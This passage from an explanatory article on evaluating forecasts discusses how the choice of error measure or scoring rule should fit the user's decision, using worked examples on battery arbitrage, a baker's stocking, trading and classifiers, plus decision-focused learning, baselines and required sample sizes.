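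| Many users, or unknown ones | A full set of probabilities | A proper scoring rule and a Murphy diagram |

Dividing by the variance makes errors count more in calm periods, when the investor takes larger positions. Salcher and colleagues extend this to several assets at once.

For batteries, *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (2026) proposes scoring timing with Kendall's rank correlation instead of absolute error. This is the share of pairs of hours that the forecast puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. In the four-hour battery example, High and Muted both score 1, while Swapped scores −0.67, even though its average error was smaller than High's.

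But Kendall's correlation gives every pair of hours the same weight, and a battery trades in only a few hours. Actual prices in that example were €50, €40, €80 and €60. A forecast that swaps the first and last prices gets one of the six pairs in the wrong order, and so does one that swaps the last two, so both score 0.67. The first still earns the owner the full €40, but the second earns only €20 because she sells in the wrong hour. Hirsch and Ziel, in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices*, suggest scoring only the ranks the battery uses. The number of cheapest hours to check, and of most expensive hours, is the battery's duration in hours times its daily cycles. For a two-hour battery that cycles once a day, that is two of each. The discharging hours also have to come after the charging hours.

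Some researchers doubt that matching the score to the decision is worth the trouble. *Forecasting and loss functions* argues that it is impractical because people use the same forecast in many ways, and that there is little evidence it would change which methods do best. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* compared common error measures in a large empirical study and found only small discrepancies between them. This suggests that the choice among magnitude scores often matters little, but it does not settle the choice between magnitude and direction, where the seven cases show much larger disagreements. A weather service whose forecasts have many uses has good reason not to match its score to one customer, but that customer can still match a score to her own decision.

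### Telling the forecaster the score

Gneiting argues that it is not meaningful to ask for a forecast without specifying what is wanted and then apply an arbitrary score. The person who wants the forecast should either tell the forecaster the score in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or a quantile, and use a score that rewards forecasting that quantity.

In his simulation of a volatile asset, the best forecaster depended on the error measure. Besides the statistician and the pessimist, the simulation included an "optimist" who forecast 5 every day. The optimist's squared error was more than four times the statistician's, but he had the lowest relative error, which divides the miss by the forecast (0.87 against the statistician's 0.97). The pessimist, who always forecast 0.05, had the lowest absolute percentage error, which divides the miss by the outcome. His was about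 one-eighteenth of the statistician's.

If the statistician had known which score would be used, she would have matched or beaten both rivals on every measure by changing her forecast to suit it. On a day when the true mean was 1, she would have forecast 1 for squared error, 0.455 for absolute error, 2.366 for relative error and almost zero for percentage error. In the three most recent business surveys that Gneiting collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents used percentage error, which can reward forecasts that are far too low.

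Asking forecasters for a quantity works only if some score rewards them for reporting it accurately. No score for single-number forecasts does this for the average result on the worst 10% of days, which the cautious battery owners wanted to maximise, so an analyst cannot rank forecasters on that number alone.

Kolassa (2020), in *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, makes a similar argument about forecasting competitions. A point forecast summarises a forecaster's whole distribution of beliefs about the outcome in one number. Each error measure is lowest, on average, for a different summary, so there is no best forecast until someone picks the measure. These summaries can differ greatly for goods that sell rarely. If a shop sells a spare part on three days out of ten, the median daily demand is zero, so a forecast of zero will be among the most accurate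 by absolute error (R-bloggers, *Are you sure you're precise?*, 2019), even though a shop that followed it would never stock the part.

### When a shortage costs more than a surplus

Suppose a baker loses 4 for every loaf she could have sold but did not bake, and 1 for every loaf left over. One more loaf saves her 4 if demand is higher than her current number and costs her 1 if it is not. She should keep adding loaves until these balance. If $F$ is the probability that demand is no higher than the number she bakes, that happens when

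$$4(1-F) = F, \qquad F = \frac{4}{4+1} = 0.8$$

A baker who loses four times as much on each item she is short as on each item left over should bake to the 80th percentile of demand, the level that demand exceeds on one day in five. In general, the right percentile is the cost of being one unit short divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of one unit left over. When the two costs are equal, this is the median, which minimizes expected absolute error, so absolute error suits a user who loses the same amount either way.

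The quantile score, or pinball loss, rewards a forecast $x$ of the quantile at level $\alpha$:

$$\text{QS}_\alpha(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(y-x) & \text{if } y \ge x \\ (1-\alpha)(x-y) & \text{if } y < x \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, this is exactly one fifth of the baker's loss. The table shows her loss if she bakes to forecasts that are best under other scores. It uses a skewed demand distribution from *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), scaled to a mean of 200 loaves a day.

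| Score the forecaster tries to minimise | Best forecast, loaves | Baker's expected daily loss |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute percentage error | 69 | 543 |
| Absolute error | 168 | 311 |
| Squared error | 200 | 271 |
| Quantile score at 80% | 299 | 224 |

All four forecasts come from the same correct beliefs about demand, but the baker who follows the percentage-error forecast loses more than twice as much as the one who asks for the right quantile.

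Quantiles do not add up across shops, which is a drawback for a company with several of them. If two shops have independent demand of this kind, each needs about 300 loaves, but a central bakery that can send loaves to either needs only about 550 in total, because shortages in one shop often coincide with surpluses in the other. With the forecasts that are best on percentage error, the shop figures add up to too little instead: 69 for each shop, but 267 for their combined demand. Only means always add up, so a company that needs its shop forecasts to match its total should ask for means and score them by squared error.

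### Putting the weight on chosen thresholds

A user who knows roughly where her thresholds lie, but not exactly, can keep a proper score and change its weights. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier score for every statement of the form "the outcome will be at most $z$". The threshold-weighted version multiplies each term by a weight $w(z)$:

$$\int \big(P(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\, w(z)\,dz$$

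Here $P(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and the bracketed indicator is 1 if the outcome was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. A river authority that worries only about levels above 5 metres could set the weight to 1 above that level and 0 below. The score is still proper, but it doesn't measure how well the forecaster predicts low water.

The weights must apply to thresholds and stay the same whatever the outcome. If the authority scored forecasters only on the days when the river flooded, a forecaster who predicted a flood every day would get the best score.

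Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, train a neural network to learn these weights when the user cannot specify them. Training adjusts the weights until the forecast scores match the losses that followed from the forecasts as closely as possible. Analysts can then rank new forecasts without running a slow planning model each time. The method cannot convert every score into any other. For example, if a forecast gives all values between 0 and 1 equal probability, the logarithmic score is the same whatever the outcome, and no rescaling will make it vary with the user's losses.

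Shahroudi and colleagues also point out that the loss a user suffers after taking the best action given a forecast is a proper score. If a forecaster reports something other than what she believes, the user picks the action that suits the report, and by the forecaster's own beliefs that action cannot have a lower expected loss than the one that suits those beliefs. But the score is often not strictly proper, since many reports lead to the same action.

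Baranovski offers a measure for people who act on the highest-risk cases, such as lenders who turn down applicants. At each cutoff, it takes the share of eventual defaulters the lender turns down minus the share of good borrowers she turns down. It then averages these differences, weighting each cutoff by how likely she is to use it. Suppose three groups of applicants have default risks of 10%, 30% and 90%. The Brier skill score weights each cutoff by the gap in risk between the groups on either side, so the first cutoff gets 0.2 and the second gets 0.6. A lender who turns down anyone above 20% uses only the first cutoff, which gets a quarter of the total weight in the Brier skill score.

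His measure does not require probabilities or costs, which makes it convenient but limits its use. Of the frost forecasters, Bold, who identified one frosty night, scores better on it than Flat, who treated all nights alike. But the fruit grower whose protection is cheap still does better with Flat.

The weight a score gives to an error should sometimes change from day to day. Wright (2026) argues in *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* that a tail-weighted score gives a market fall the same weight every day, although a forecast error costs a trader more when markets are illiquid or she is close to a trading limit. He corrected probability forecasts for equity index futures, giving more weight to the errors that would most affect trades after costs. The loss from decisions fell by more than 30%, and the trader hit her limits 5.1%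 of the time instead of 16.0%. The Sharpe ratio rose from −3.62 to −2.29. Both ratios reflect losses in a falling market, and a trader who stayed out would have done better, so the result is evidence that the correction reduced losses, not that the forecast was profitable.

Other users, such as a mechanic who replaces the part most likely to be faulty, act only on the most likely outcome. The Brier score can favour the wrong forecast for them. Suppose there are three possible faults. A forecast of 51%, 49% and 0% scores 0.520 (on Brier's original scale) if the second fault is the real one, and the mechanic replaces the wrong part. A forecast of 34%, 33% and 33% gets a worse score of 0.653 if the first fault is the real one, even though the mechanic replaces the right part.

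In *Minimal Superior Penalties*, Ahmadian (2026) studies a remedy that adds a fixed penalty whenever the outcome given the highest probability doesn't occur. With $c$ possible outcomes, any penalty above $\tfrac12 - \tfrac1c$ ensures that every forecast that favored the right outcome scores better than every forecast that favored a wrong one. This threshold is zero for two outcomes and 0.167 for three, where it is a quarter of the penalty that earlier work proposed. With a fixed rule for ties, the score stays strictly proper, because a forecaster who reports her beliefs already gives the highest probability to the outcome she thinks most likely.

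It is unclear whether the penalty helps in practice. Ahmadian used the penalised score to choose which version of a classifier to keep during training. In the ten-class tests, larger penalties were associated with better classifiers, but he could not distinguish the gains from noise, and a test with 47 classes did not show the pattern.

### Training a model on the decision itself

Scores are also used to train models. Most models learn by minimising squared error, but decision-focused learning trains a model to reduce the loss from decisions based on its forecasts. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions, $x$. The straight line that best fits past costs puts the switch between routes at $x=4$, but the driver should switch at about $x=1$. Another line fits the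 data much worse but puts the switch in nearly the right place.

The method is hard to apply directly because a small change in a model usually leaves the decision, and so the loss, unchanged. This gives the training algorithm no direction in which to adjust the model, so researchers train on substitute losses that change more gradually. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) shows that the training signal from decision loss is the signal from squared error after removing the parts of the error that don't affect the decision. For a battery owner, those parts would include the same €30 error in every hour.

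According to Liu, training on decisions helps most when the model has the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Such a model can't avoid errors, but decision training moves them to places where they do little harm. If the model has the right form, squared error usually learns faster, because decision loss discards much of the information in the data. Combining the two can work better than using either alone. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025), a combined method made the decisions with the smallest losses in most of five test settings, including choosing items under a weight limit and dividing a budget.

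A large battery test was less encouraging for decision-trained models. Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, compared five such models with ordinary statistical forecasts in India's day-ahead electricity market. Over 1,158 days, a simple average of three statistical forecasts beat all five. Its lead over the best model was worth about 47,000 rupees a year for a one-megawatt battery, or 0.7% of the profit from perfect foresight. On 53 later days, when 62% of prices were at the legal maximum, no decision-trained model beat the average, but most of the differences were too small to rule out chance. Mukherjee and Panda had first found that average in exploratory work on the full Indian sample, which included those 1,158 days, so the main test was not a fully independent check.

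Adjusting a forecast before acting on it can reduce its error but make it less useful. A battery's profit barely depends on the general level of prices, so training a model to improve trading decisions does little to keep that level right. After brief training, one model's forecasts were about 2,450 rupees per megawatt-hour too high in the year used for tuning. Operators naturally lower any forecast above the legal maximum price to that maximum. This always reduces the error, but it can flatten the price peaks that make trading worthwhile.

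Suppose the maximum price is 10, actual prices are 5 and then 10, and buying and selling cost 4 in total. If the forecast is 7 and then 14, the predicted gap is 7, so the owner trades and earns 1. Cutting the forecast to the maximum changes it to 7 and then 10. The mean squared error falls from 10 to 2, but the predicted gap is now 3, which is less than the cost of trading, so the owner does not trade.

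Campbell and Thompson also benefited from replacing negative forecasts of stock returns with zero, but a battery owner relies on the difference between two forecasts. Users should therefore score a forecast in the form they will act on.

Longer training removed most of the error in level but did not change the ranking. A sensible default is to train on squared error and use the decision loss to choose between the resulting models. Training on the decision loss itself is worth trying when there is reason to suspect that the model's form is wrong.

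### Choosing a baseline

A baseline should use everything the user could have known at the time. Campbell and Thompson calculated their historical average return from data back to 1871, although many of their predictors had much shorter histories. The longer record made the average harder to beat, but an investor would have had those data.

The baselines should also include any simple method whose output is fed into the model. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) tested general-purpose AI forecasters under rules fixed in advance. One model's five-minute volatility forecasts for Nasdaq futures had a 2.9% lower error score than a standard statistical model's. But its input included a simple weighted average of recent volatility, and that average alone beat the standard model by 4.5%.

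The same study shows why a trader also needs to compare profits with a baseline, such as buying every day. Another model ranked days by their returns better than chance would explain, and did so again on new data. But trading on its forecasts earned $4,682, less than buying every day would have earned and within the range of results from random trades. In a rising market, a forecaster can be fairly good at telling better days from worse ones and still lose money by selling on days when prices rise.

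### How much data a comparison needs

Let $d$ be a forecaster's average advantage per decision and $s$ the standard deviation of that advantage from one decision to the next. The number of independent decisions needed for the expected result to stand 1.96 standard errors above zero is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

For a hit rate of 55% against 50%, $d$ is 0.05 and $s$ is 0.5, so $n$ is about 385. For an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the average yearly return is half its standard deviation, so $n$ is about 15 years.

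These figures are minimums. A forecaster who really has that skill would pass the test only about half the time, since her results are as likely to fall below their expected value as above it. She would need about 780 calls, or 31 years, for an 80% chance of passing.

Two forecasters who serve the same user can be compared only on the occasions when their forecasts lead to different actions. Suppose they disagree on one day in ten, and the better one is right on 60% of those days. By the formula, a trader needs 96 disagreements, or about 960 days of forecasts, to tell which one is better.

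Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect a skilled AI forecaster to beat a busy prediction market's Brier score by only about 0.01 to 0.03, because the market's prices are already close to calibrated. Under their assumptions, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a test would need about 1,400 forecasts if the improvement is 0.01 and about 160 if it is 0.03.

### Why not just use profit?

A trader might skip these scores and pick whichever forecast has made the most money. This is close to right if she always applies the same trading rule. For a buyer with one threshold, the difference between two forecasters' profits exactly equals the difference between their threshold losses.

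But profit is a noisy measure because a few large moves dominate it. If a forecaster is equally reliable on large and small moves, her skill takes longer to show up in profit than in hit rate. Based on Zhang's estimate for the S&P 500, a 55% hit rate would take about 385 daily calls to detect from hits and about 700 from profits. If a forecaster is more reliable on large moves, hit rate will understate her skill however many calls she makes, so it is worth waiting for the extra data that profit requires.

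The choice of profit measure also affects which forecasting method ranks best. In *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, Serafin and Nitka judged price forecasts for battery trading by total profit, profit per trade and Sharpe ratio. The best method varied with the measure, the market and the year.

Profit also depends on the strategy that turns a forecast into trades. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) tested batteries that trade with price limits and found that the profit rankings changed considerably depending on how those limits were set. If an owner tries many settings and reports only the best result, part of the reported profit will be due to luck.

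She can reduce these problems by choosing the trading rule, the costs and the test period before she looks at any results. She can then use a score that counts every observation, such as squared error or a proper scoring rule, to remove the clearly poor forecasts, and compare the rest on profit under her trading rule. If the difference in profit between two forecasts is smaller than the noise, she has no good reason to pay more for either, and an average of the two may serve her better, as it did in the Indian battery test.
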